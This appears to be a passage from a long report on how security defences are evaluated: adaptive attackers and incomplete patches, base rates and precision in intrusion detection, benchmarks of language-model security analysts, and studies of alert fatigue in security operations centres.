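Rice and colleagues also found that CAGE 4 scores are noisy. Identical copies of a defender can differ by up to 15 points on the same 100 simulated episodes, because the defender makes some choices at random. Fewer than five points separate first and second place on the leaderboard, so noise could easily explain a narrow lead over a rival, although a sixfold increase in losses is far too large to be noise. Also, 41% of KEEP's losses against the usual attacker were one-point penalties for restoring machines,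 so a low score can result from frequent restoration as well as from successful attacks.

### Attackers who come back after a patch

Outside simulators, some of the best evidence comes from zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has checked how many are variants of already public flaws. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) put the share at 25% for 2020. Stone (2022) counted at least nine out of 18 in the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 out of 41 for all of 2022.

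Several of the patches resemble the bad patch on the warehouse server. Developers of Windows and of Chromium, the browser that Chrome is built on, had blocked the route that the PoC took without fixing the cause, so attackers reached the same flaw another way. An iPhone patch checked that a size was not too large but did not check that it was not too small. In WebKit, the engine behind the Safari browser, developers fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally brought it back in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

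Google therefore calls a patch complete only if it stops every way of exploiting the flaw and covers every place the same flaw occurs.

These counts give the share of exploited flaws that were variants, not the rate at which patches fail. Calculating a failure rate would require dividing by the number of patches, most of which attackers never get past or never try to. Some variants were the same mistake in a different part of the software, which the original patch may never have covered. The counts also don't show whether the attackers had read the patch or found the variant independently. Google offers several explanations for the rising share, including that defenders have become better at recognising variants.

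The total number of exploited zero-days is no better as a measure. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 the year before. Google points out that faster repairs can also raise the number, because attackers who lose one exploit need another, so the increase is not necessarily bad news.

Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete or open to bypass. In November 2026, Zyxel had to fix a flaw in its GS1900 network switches again after researchers showed that the earlier patch didn't block the exploit (*Zyxel GS1900 Patch Fails to Block Zero-Day Exploit Allowing Root Command Execution*, The Hacker News, 2026). If the exploit worked unchanged, replaying it would have revealed the problem, so finding an incomplete patch doesn't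 always take a clever attacker.

*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework, discovered by Google, that analyses security patches and generates exploits. The framework mainly endangers people who haven't installed a patch, since the patch reveals where the old flaw was. Getting past an installed patch is a different task, and there is little evidence on how well AI does it.

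The closest experiment is in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026). An AI agent called PAGENT tried to write inputs that trigger known flaws, and some of its inputs also crashed the patched program. It produced almost three times as many such inputs as any other agent in the comparison. Each one means either that the patch was incomplete or that the agent had happened to find a different flaw nearby. The paper attributes most of them to feedback on which parts of the code the agent had reached, which encouraged it to explore around the flaw. These crashes were therefore more a by-product of exploration than the result of a deliberate attempt to defeat a patch. A direct test would show the agent the patch, ask it to find a way around it, and have someone check whether each success came from the original flaw.

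In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the software company 1Password, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws. A patch passed only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Few patches passed, and the models often closed only some of the routes. Six deliberately complex flaws can't establish a general failure rate. Checking a patch against a list of known routes is also much better than checking it against a single crashing input, but the list is fixed, so the test doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the patch.

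### Defences that only make attacks more expensive

Worst-case scoring can undervalue a useful defence. Suppose breaking into the warehouse server takes an hour without a defence and 200 hours with it. Faced with that delay, many thieves would give up or pick another warehouse. But if the attacker has unlimited time, W is 100% in both cases, so the defence appears worthless. If the attacker has only eight hours, W may be 100% without the defence and close to zero with it.

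Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption does. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but for an owner deciding whether to install a defence, what matters is how hard it is to break. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, compares security tools to a fishing net that isn't useless just because some fish will always slip through.

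Browser data provide some evidence that attackers change what they do when attacks become harder. Exploited zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, while browser makers were adding protections that make flaws harder to exploit. Google thinks the protections contributed to the fall, but also that attackers moved to other parts of the device, using attacks that don't need the victim to click on anything. Some of the fall in browser attacks therefore probably meant more attacks elsewhere.

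Another objection to worst-case scoring is that many attackers never adapt. They send the same phishing emails to everyone or use old exploits on machines that nobody has updated, and Google lists such methods among the reasons why attackers may need fewer zero-days. If a share q of attackers adapt and the rest pick at random from the fixed set, the overall success rate is:

(1 − q) × F + q × W

For the filter that stops 98 of 100 recorded attacks, F is 2% and W is 100%. If 5% of attackers adapt, the overall success rate is 6.9%, which is much closer to F than to W and so supports the objection. But the adaptive 5% cause 72% of the break-ins, and a test that leaves them out misses those break-ins.

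The value of q is a guess, and it probably won't stay constant. One capable attacker can find a way past the filter and sell it to people who could not have found it themselves. AI tools that study defences would also make it easier for attackers to adapt.

### What a fair test would state

A reader can interpret an adaptive test only if the assessor reports how hard the attackers tried and what they had to work with. The main points are:

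1. The exact version and settings of the defence, and of the system it protects.
2. What the attackers knew: whether they could read the code or patch, see the defender's responses, or only observe whether they got in.
3. What they could spend, including tries, computing, money and working hours, with results at more than one budget.
4. Who or what the attackers were, and the result for each one, including the fixed attacks.
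5. How the same attackers did with no defence, with a simple one, and with one that has a known weakness.
6. What counted as success, how much results varied between repeated runs, and what the defence cost ordinary users.

Published comparisons often omit basic details. Rice and colleagues checked whether five tables comparing CAGE 4 defenders or attackers specified the exact software, the handling of random choices, the rule for judging success and the attacker. None of the tables specified all four.

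A useful report on the warehouse server might read like this. Three testers and two AI agents studied the patch and spent 40 hours each trying to become an administrator, with unlimited log-in attempts. None succeeded, and all the customers' existing names still worked. Given ten copies of the server with planted flaws, the same group broke into nine, usually within three hours. An owner could learn a good deal from this report, even though an attacker with 400 hours might still get in.

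## Laboratory tests of threat detection and the arithmetic of rare attacks

A determined attacker may get past any patch, so the owner of the warehouse server also needs to notice break-ins. A detector is a program that watches activity on a computer or network and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. It can do very well on the labelled recordings that assessors use and still be useless in practice, mainly because attacks are much rarer in real activity than in most of those recordings.

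### From a detection rate to a precision

Three numbers determine how far an operator can trust an alert. The detection rate, D, is the share of malicious events that raise an alert. The false positive rate, F, is the share of harmless events that raise one. The base rate, π, is the share of all events that are malicious.

Out of N events, πN are malicious, and the detector flags DπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags F(1 − π)N of those. Precision, the share of alerts that point to a real attack, is therefore:

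precision = Dπ / [Dπ + F(1 − π)]

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alert given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alert.

Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, of which 20 are malicious. The detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. Before buying it, the company tested it on 1,000 recorded events, half of them malicious. On average, the results would be:

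| | In service, per day | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 20 | 500 |
| Harmless events | 999,980 | 500 |
| True alerts | 19.8 | 495 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 99.9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in service it raises about 50 false alerts for every true one. If each alert takes ten minutes, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to investigate them all. Attack tests don't have this problem, because a captured flag proves a break-in no matter how many harmless events surround it.

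Catching more attacks would hardly improve the precision, since even perfect detection would add only one true alert every five days. Reducing the false positive rate would help far more. A rate of 0.002% would bring the precision to about 50%, but a test with 500 harmless events can't show that a detector's rate is this low. By the rule of three, the assessor would need 150,000 harmless events without a false alert to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.002%.

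An alert with a precision of 2% is still very informative, because it raises the odds that an event is malicious from 1:50,000 to about 1:50. A second check of the same quality would raise them to about 20:1 if its errors were independent of the detector's. The errors are often correlated, however. For example, both may flag a nightly backup as theft because it copies thousands of files.

### Why good laboratory results did not carry over

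Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in a 1999 conference paper, which he expanded the following year into a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, which gives the same base rate as the example above. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alerts are real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% are. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful a detector can be.

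Several of the detectors with published results had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for this imaginary site, though a few came close to the required rate. Axelsson suspected that some tests were too easy. In an evaluation for DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors, but false positive rates didn't rise. Axelsson guessed that the organisers had varied the attacks but kept the harmless traffic much the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless traffic that could set off false alarms.

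Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate in this argument was an assumption. The calculation also treats each event separately, whereas real intruders usually take several steps. If an intrusion has five steps and the detector independently catches each one half the time, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. A defender can therefore accept a lower detection rate per event in exchange for fewer false alarms.

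A decade later, detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever is unusual had produced many good results in papers, but few operators used them. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson offered several explanations. Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at picking out something new. Mistakes also do more harm in this work than in a task like recommending books, because every false alert takes up an analyst's time. Network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless, as when a new warehouse opens and fifty people log in for the first time. An operator who knows that activity is unusual therefore still doesn't know whether it is an attack. Researchers also had little realistic data to test on, because companies seldom share records of their traffic.

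Sommer and Paxson recommended looking for a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and finding out both why a detector works and how often. Their account suggests that adjusting a laboratory score for the base rate isn't enough, because the false positive rate can be much higher on a real network than in the laboratory.

In 2022 Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences. They looked for ten common errors, including neglect of the base rate, and found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, where the test data don't represent the data the detector will process in real use. In research on Android malware, for example, the harmless apps often came from Google's store and the malicious ones from elsewhere, so a detector could score well by recognising where an app came from.

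*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) shows that a detector can score well and still raise many false alerts. It tests detectors of DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines. One neural network scored 99.35% on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, with a false positive rate of 0.56%. At 340 decisions a second, the rate the team measured on its testbed, that comes to almost two false alerts every second. When the team tested the neural network on traffic from days excluded from training, the false positive rate rose to 45%. F1 fell only to 95.6%, because that test contained so many attacks that the false alerts barely affected the score.

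### Language models as security analysts

Recent tests often have a language model investigate after an alert, as an analyst would. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models with multiple-choice questions about malware logs and reports on attackers. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), built largely at Microsoft, requires models to search the logs of a fictional company to answer questions about eight simulated attacks.

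Other tests include harmless activity. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, part of which has models judge whether an alert is true or false. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on finding malicious activity in computer logs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, in which a model investigates an alert on a replayed network and either dismisses it or passes it to a human.

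| Test | Malicious share | Grading | Best result | Counts false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | All the malware samples | All the right options and no wrong ones | 34% on malware, 53% on reports | No |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Every question concerns an attack | Match with a known answer, with partial credit | 0.606 out of 1 | No |
| SIABench, main alert set | 50 of 100 alerts | True or false alert | 96% | Yes |
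| HIDBench | 0.004% to 6% | Comparison with labelled activity | Varies widely by recording | Yes |
| ALERT-BENCH | 225 of 1,247 alerts | Dismiss or pass on | 96% on F1 | Yes |

The scores in the top two rows come from models released in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But no score on these tests would give a false positive rate. On CyberSOCEval a model loses marks for choosing a wrong option, but the test includes no harmless files that a model could wrongly call malicious. Deason and colleagues warn against treating the scores as predictions of performance in production. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) objects that multiple-choice questions also don't require the model to extract evidence from raw records. Its own test has models look for insider threats in a 51-day stream of synthetic data.

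ExCyTIn-Bench requires models to find the evidence themselves. A model that gives the wrong final answer can still earn 0.4 points for finding the step just before it, and 0.16 for the step before that. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, but because of this partial credit, that doesn't mean it answered 61% of questions correctly.

The logs in ExCyTIn-Bench also include alerts from other security products. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with the full logs, 0.213 when the researchers removed the alerts, and 0.459 when they removed everything except the alerts. The alerts help partly because the researchers wrote the questions from the alert records. Still, much of the score reflects how well a model follows up an attack that another detector has already noticed. Finding an attack unaided seems to be harder. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Chona and colleagues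 in which leading models failed badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints.

On SIABench's main alert set, Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96 of the 100 alerts correctly. Its four mistakes were all false alerts that it took for real ones, and since the set had 50 false alerts, its false positive rate was 8%. If it performed the same way on the company's 1,020 daily alerts, it would pass on all 20 true ones and about 80 false ones. That would save the analysts about 90% of their work and raise precision from 2% to 20%, though four out of five alerts that reached them would still be false. Because the test had only 50 false alerts, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, which means 30 to 190 false alerts a day.

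A perfect score on a small test can be weak evidence that a detector works. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a language-model agent with perfect precision and recall (the detection rate) on six synthetic alerts. A simpler program in the same test had a recall of 0.75, so four of the six alerts must have been attacks and two harmless. An agent that flags half of all harmless alerts would still leave both of these unflagged a quarter of the time.

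### Two tests that come closer to real conditions

HIDBench has the most realistic share of malicious activity, and its results vary widely between recordings. Six of its nine recordings come from two DARPA exercises. On the CADETS recordings, the models' average precision was 0.84 in the earlier exercise and 0.24 in the later one, where harmless activity was noisier. On the THEIA recordings, it fell from 0.78 to 0.07.

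A model can also achieve high precision by flagging almost nothing. On the earlier THEIA recording, GPT-4.1 had perfect precision but a Matthews correlation of only 0.25. That measure also penalises missed attacks, and a perfect score is 1. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-4.1 found roughly 6% of the malicious items.

Even HIDBench makes detection easier than it would be on a real network. Sun and colleagues cut each recording around a known attack, keeping a stretch as long as the attack on each side, so an attack is under way for a third of each excerpt. Real networks have much less malicious activity on most days, and on a day with no attack every alert is false. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 0.01% of harmless events in the earlier DARPA recordings, but at that rate a million harmless events would still produce about 100 false alerts.

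In ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, missed at least 40% of the attack alerts with each of the five standard ways of organising its investigation. When a search for related activity found no records, the model usually dismissed the alert, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge the dispute. AIDA missed 3% of the attack alerts.

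AIDA caught more attacks than the best standard approach, a single pass with a few searches, but it also raised more false alarms. The published rates imply that AIDA flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, while the single pass flagged one. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test. If they made up 1%, the single pass would catch 60 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 alerts, with about 10 false alarms, and AIDA would catch 97, with about 116. Most owners would probably still choose AIDA, but its precision would drop from 95% in the test to about 45%.

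The choice of alerts is a bigger weakness. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that fire when a web server reports errors, and none of the harmless alerts came from either rule. A one-line script that passed on every alert from those two rules would beat AIDA, catching 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. On a real web server, where broken links and search engines cause errors all day, the same script would constantly raise false alarms. The models hadn't seen labelled examples, so they couldn't have learned this shortcut, but the test doesn't measure how often they would mistake a harmless web error for an attack.

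### Attacks that nobody recorded

To count mistakes, an assessor needs the correct label for every event, known as ground truth. On a live network, an event usually gets the label "attack" only if somebody noticed the attack, so undetected attacks are recorded as harmless.

This distorts any comparison between an old detector and a new one, because each real attack that only the new one catches counts as a false alarm and lowers its measured precision. Suppose 20 attacks took place and the old detector caught 12. A new detector catches all 20 and raises no false alarms. In the records, the new detector has 12 true alerts and eight false ones, so its precision appears to be 60% instead of 100%. The old detector appears to have caught every attack.

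Checking a random sample for missed attacks rarely works when attacks are this uncommon. An analyst who examined 10,000 of the day's million events would have about an 8% chance of finding any of the eight attacks. Analysts can also compare two detectors. If one finds 12 attacks, the other finds ten, and six are the same, the second has found half of the first one's attacks. This suggests that its ten are about half of the total, or that there were about 20 attacks in all. But this estimate assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently. A stealthy attack is likely to escape both, so the true number is probably higher.

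Assessors therefore mostly stage the attacks themselves, so that they know what happened. Labelling still requires judgement. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), two researchers traced the flow of information through each recording by hand to decide what belonged to an attack. Sun and colleagues counted only what the official account of an attack lists, whereas some earlier studies also counted anything that had been in contact with the attack. An alert about a program that had only been in contact with the attack is a false alarm under the narrower rule but a success under the wider one. Tsegai and colleagues labelled an alert harmless if it matched nothing in the record of the staged attack.

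Sometimes the logs don't contain the evidence, and a fair test shouldn't mark a model down for that. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, varied which logs a simulated company had kept and worked out which of the attacker's actions a model could still have established from them. On average, 11 models gathered enough evidence to establish 44.3% of those actions, but the evidence they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%.

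Staging attacks gives assessors complete labels, but only for the attacks they thought of. It can't show how many real intruders get past the detector unnoticed, including those who design their attacks to avoid it.

### What each measure hides

Accuracy, the share of events a detector classifies correctly, is nearly meaningless when attacks are rare. The company's detector is 99.9% accurate in use, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.998% accurate.

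Most detectors give each event a score, and the operator sets the threshold for raising an alert. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The base rate doesn't affect the AUC, so it is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't show how well they will work in service. Suppose 1,000 of the company's harmless events score higher than all 20 attacks, and the attacks score higher than everything else. The AUC is 0.999, but an analyst who checks the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts finds no attacks.

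Real detectors show milder versions of this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested methods for detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had a respectable AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, with a base rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. Precision also depended on which harmless activity the test included, because several detectors flagged harmless runs more often when those runs resembled attacks.

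Precision at a fixed alert budget is closer to what a security team experiences. If the team can investigate 100 alerts a day, the assessor takes the 100 highest-scoring events and counts the attacks among them. Finding 15 of the 20 attacks would mean a precision of 15% and a detection rate of 75%. Even a perfect detector couldn't exceed 20% precision, so the figure means little without the base rate. Precision also counts all attacks equally. The 15 alerts could all come from one clumsy intruder, while a more dangerous intruder's activity ranks just below the cut-off.

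An owner can weigh the workload by looking at the staff time spent per true alert. At ten minutes each, the company's 1,020 alerts take 170 hours, or about 8.6 hours for every real attack. That may be worthwhile if each attack would have caused large losses, so a precision of 2% isn't always too low. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that, to prevent fraud, calling a customer back before a large transfer can be worthwhile even if most of the calls are unnecessary. It also suggests limiting checks to large transfers, where attacks should be more common and precision therefore higher.

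But the cost per true alert leaves out the attacks that the detector misses. A detector that flags one blatant attack a day and nothing else would cost ten minutes per true alert and miss the other 19. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma: acting on every alert is expensive, and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. A fuller measure would add the two kinds of cost:

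total cost = c × A + L × M

Here c is the cost of investigating an alert, A the number of alerts, L the average loss from a missed attack and M the number of missed attacks. An assessor can measure c and A on a live network. M is hard to determine because ground truth is lacking, and L depends on harm that may never have happened. The formula also assumes that an analyst gives the thousandth alert of the day as much attention as the first.

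## Surveys and interviews with the people who handle alerts

In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A detection tool that Target had recently bought for $1.6 million spotted the malware and raised an alarm, which would have counted as a success in a laboratory test. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off.

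Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) begin *99% False Positives* with this case, then ask staff in security operations centres how they decide which alerts to believe. Staff in these centres watch an organisation's computers for attacks.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Twenty practitioners answered an online survey, and the researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of them British. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. But they were evenly split on whether intrusion detection systems are inadequate.

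The interviews help explain this. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of alerts are false, which is the figure in the title. That means a precision of about 1%, not a false positive rate of 99%. Most of these false alerts were what analysts call benign triggers, where the detection rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a folding side table called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alert. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off without missing real attacks.

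Analysts often need knowledge that isn't in the logs to recognise that an alert has a benign cause. One analyst investigated why a customer's network had gone quiet on a Friday and found that the customer had a different working week. Another team investigated a burst of strange traffic from a security tool that colleagues had just installed. A detector's false alerts therefore depend partly on the information it has about the organisation.

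Interviews are good evidence of how analysts reason and what pressures they face. Some who worked for outside customers said they reported almost anything suspicious for fear of looking incompetent. But the researchers found these analysts through their own contacts, and memory is unreliable. Analysts also can't say how many attacks they missed, because they never noticed them.

People in the same centre can also describe it differently. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that managers and analysts disagreed about how their centres worked. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey from the training organisation SANS, 59% of security executives thought management paid close attention to hiring and keeping staff, compared with 32% of practitioners.

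### How many alerts nobody examines

Recent surveys suggest that teams leave between a quarter and two thirds of their alerts unexamined, but the figures mostly come from companies that sell a remedy. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a figure of 28%, from a survey of 250 professionals by Prophet Security, a vendor. According to TechSpective (2026), a Ponemon Institute survey funded by Crogl, which sells AI for investigating alerts, found that teams investigate fewer than half. BriefGlance's *AI Overload*, apparently describing the same survey, puts the figure at 37%. An article in The Hacker News (2026), based on a vendor's data, says that about 60% of alerts go unreviewed.

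The surveys probably differ in what they count as an investigation, which could be a glance or an hour's work. All these sponsors benefit from a high figure, though that doesn't make the figures false.

Prophet Security also found that 60% of respondents knew of an uninvestigated alert that later became a serious incident. This figure doesn't measure how often ignored alerts are dangerous, because a single case is enough for a respondent to answer yes. A centre that receives 1,000 alerts a day and ignores 28% of them ignores about 100,000 a year, and its staff could truthfully answer yes if just one of those had led to a serious incident.

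Another common figure is that two thirds of teams can't keep pace with their alerts. Mathias Fuchs's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a SANS Institute paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, attributes this figure to the previous year's SANS survey. The published text of that survey, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, doesn't contain the figure, so its basis is unclear. Fuchs also writes that many organisations leave nearly half their alerts uninvestigated.

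The paper's arithmetic is easier to check. Spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take 750 hours, or 94 people working eight hours without a break. In the 2025 SANS survey, the usual size of a fully staffed centre was two to ten people. A centre of that size couldn't examine so many alerts by hand, even if the survey percentages are wrong.

### Rare attacks and unreliable alarms

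Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling many alerts, most of them false. Experiments can distinguish it from a shortage of time.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), 52 volunteers at a university acted as junior analysts. Each judged 50 simulated alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant places, such as Seattle and Moscow, within a couple of hours. One group's alerts included 25 real ones, while the other's included seven.

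The second group took 40% longer than the first, and its median precision was 33%, compared with 80%. The second group caught 69% of the real alerts on average and the first caught 78%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The fall in precision is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because precision falls whenever real attacks become rarer. If the second group had judged each kind of alert exactly as the first did, its precision would still have dropped to roughly 40%. The extra time is better evidence that false alerts change how people work. With only seven real alerts per person, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest increase in missed attacks.

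Layman and Roden also summarise experiments that did find such an increase. Sawyer and Hancock reported in 2018 that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer, and that the effect appeared when only 1% were malicious. In 2012, Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alerts of which 52% were real and another on alerts of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged alerts of which 32% were real. The group trained on more real alerts caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms, so the difference came from what people had learned to expect.

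People also adjust their response to how reliable they think an alarm is. When operators were told in experiments that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, they acted on about that share of its warnings. If alerts were right 2% of the time and analysts likewise acted on a random 2% of them, they would catch 2% of the attacks the detector flagged. Analysts can look at the evidence, so they should do better. But when operators can't check an alarm, they tend to act on every warning or ignore them all.

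Most of this evidence comes from short sessions, often with novices, so it can't show how months of false alerts affect professionals. The interviews help fill this gap. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they had lost respect for tools that gave no reason for their alerts.

### How a better detector can catch fewer attacks

Suppose a company faces 20 attacks a day and its team has time to read 200 alerts. The team recognises every real attack it reads about, but can't tell which alerts to read first.

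| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alerts | 186 | 981 |
| Total alerts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share the team can read | 100% | 20% |
| Attacks the team catches | 14 | about 4 |

Detector B detects 95% of attacks and Detector A detects 70%, but the team catches more than three times as many attacks with A as with B. If the extra false alerts also slow the team down as much as they did in Layman and Roden's experiment, the team catches fewer than three attacks with B.

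Detector B would do better if the alerts were ranked so that the first 200 included at least 15 of the 19 real ones. AI could do this ranking, but it can also make the order worse. *CT0* (2026), which presents an AI model for cybersecurity, tested the model on 1.59 million alerts in 47,064 groups, with enough time to review a quarter of the groups. The model's ranking placed 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks in that quarter. Choosing at random would have included about 25% of them, and ranking the groups by how many alerts they contained included 42.4%. The model was given little more than the name of each alert and a rough count, so a system with more information might do much better.

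### Scores for AI systems that close alerts

Many systems close alerts that they classify as harmless. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes one in commercial use that removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones. *CORTEX* (2025) describes another, AACT, that learns from analysts' past actions which alerts to close. If the analysts regularly dismissed a certain kind of attack, such a system could learn to dismiss it too.

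Operators often judge these systems by the number of alerts closed, the time to respond, or agreement with analysts. All three can improve while the system misses more attacks. Suppose a company's detector raises 1,020 alerts in a day, 20 of them real, and a program instantly closes them all. The program agrees with a perfect analyst on 98% of alerts but misses every attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of research, defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts that never receive a decision. The program reduces that rate to zero as well.

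Less extreme versions of this happen in tests. Using GPT-4.1, Tsegai and colleagues tested a method that takes a majority vote among three separate AI investigations. It sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, the fewest of the five standard methods, but closed 54.2% of the alerts about real attacks. About 89% of its closures were still correct because most alerts were harmless.

Time to respond has a similar weakness, since wrongly closing an alert about a real attack takes less time than dealing with the attack. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that centres adopting Microsoft's Security Copilot resolved incidents 30% faster. They acknowledge that other differences between the centres could explain this. Even if Copilot caused the whole improvement, the figure wouldn't show whether more of the decisions were right.

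Measuring how often an AI system agrees with analysts is only as reliable as the analysts' own judgement. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alerts from that centre. The employees judged 83% of the alerts correctly but seldom gave a correct reason. An AI system scored on agreement with them would have got 83% if it were always right and 100% if it repeated all their judgements, including the mistakes.

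Agreement can also depend on presentation. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Six analysts used it on 108 cases, reusing at least part of its text in 91% but accepting its verdict in only 67%. After the researchers added screenshots of the evidence, the median similarity between draft and final report rose from 50% to 97%, although the analysis hadn't changed. Only three cases came before the screenshots, so the size of the increase is unreliable.

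The analysts had good reasons for some of their disagreements. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant marked as uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those came from a single rule about a kind of network connection that students often set up. The study can't show whether any of these closures was wrong.

### When people trust a verdict of "harmless"

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by staff as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts to work with or without the AI agent's help, and each judged 25 emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mainly because Bono counted the emails the agent considered harmless as closed by the agent, as they are in the product.

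The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. With the agent's precision and detection rate both at 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's own large-scale measurements, analysts still found five times as many malicious emails per minute. But they and the agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. That difference isn't statistically significant, so the agent may or may not have caused more misses, and the speed figure would be high in either case.

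To see how people handle the agent's mistakes, Bono labelled some malicious emails harmless and attached a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the label missed 46% of these emails, and analysts without the agent missed 17%. Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, but the reviewers still caught 54% of its mistakes. By the trial's figures, having them read the cleared emails as well would raise the share of malicious emails caught from 70% to about 81%. They would have to read five times as many emails, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed email can do.

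### Re-examining a random sample of closed alerts

In a test with known answers, assessors can count the misses. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent missed 14 of 475 true incidents. In a working centre, nobody knows for certain which alerts are true incidents, and staff seldom reopen a closed alert. The centre can estimate its misses by having analysts re-examine a random sample of closed alerts.

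Suppose that over 30 days an AI system closes 27,600 of the company's alerts and passes 3,000 on to analysts, who confirm 540 attacks among them. The owner wants to know whether the system misses more than 10% of the attacks that raise an alert. With 540 caught, a 10% miss rate would mean 60 attacks among the closed alerts.

Analysts re-examine a random 5% of the closed alerts, or 1,380. Each hidden attack has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 60 stay out is:

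0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If the analysts find no attacks, the owner can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. At ten minutes per alert, the check takes 230 hours, while re-reading every closed alert would take 4,600.

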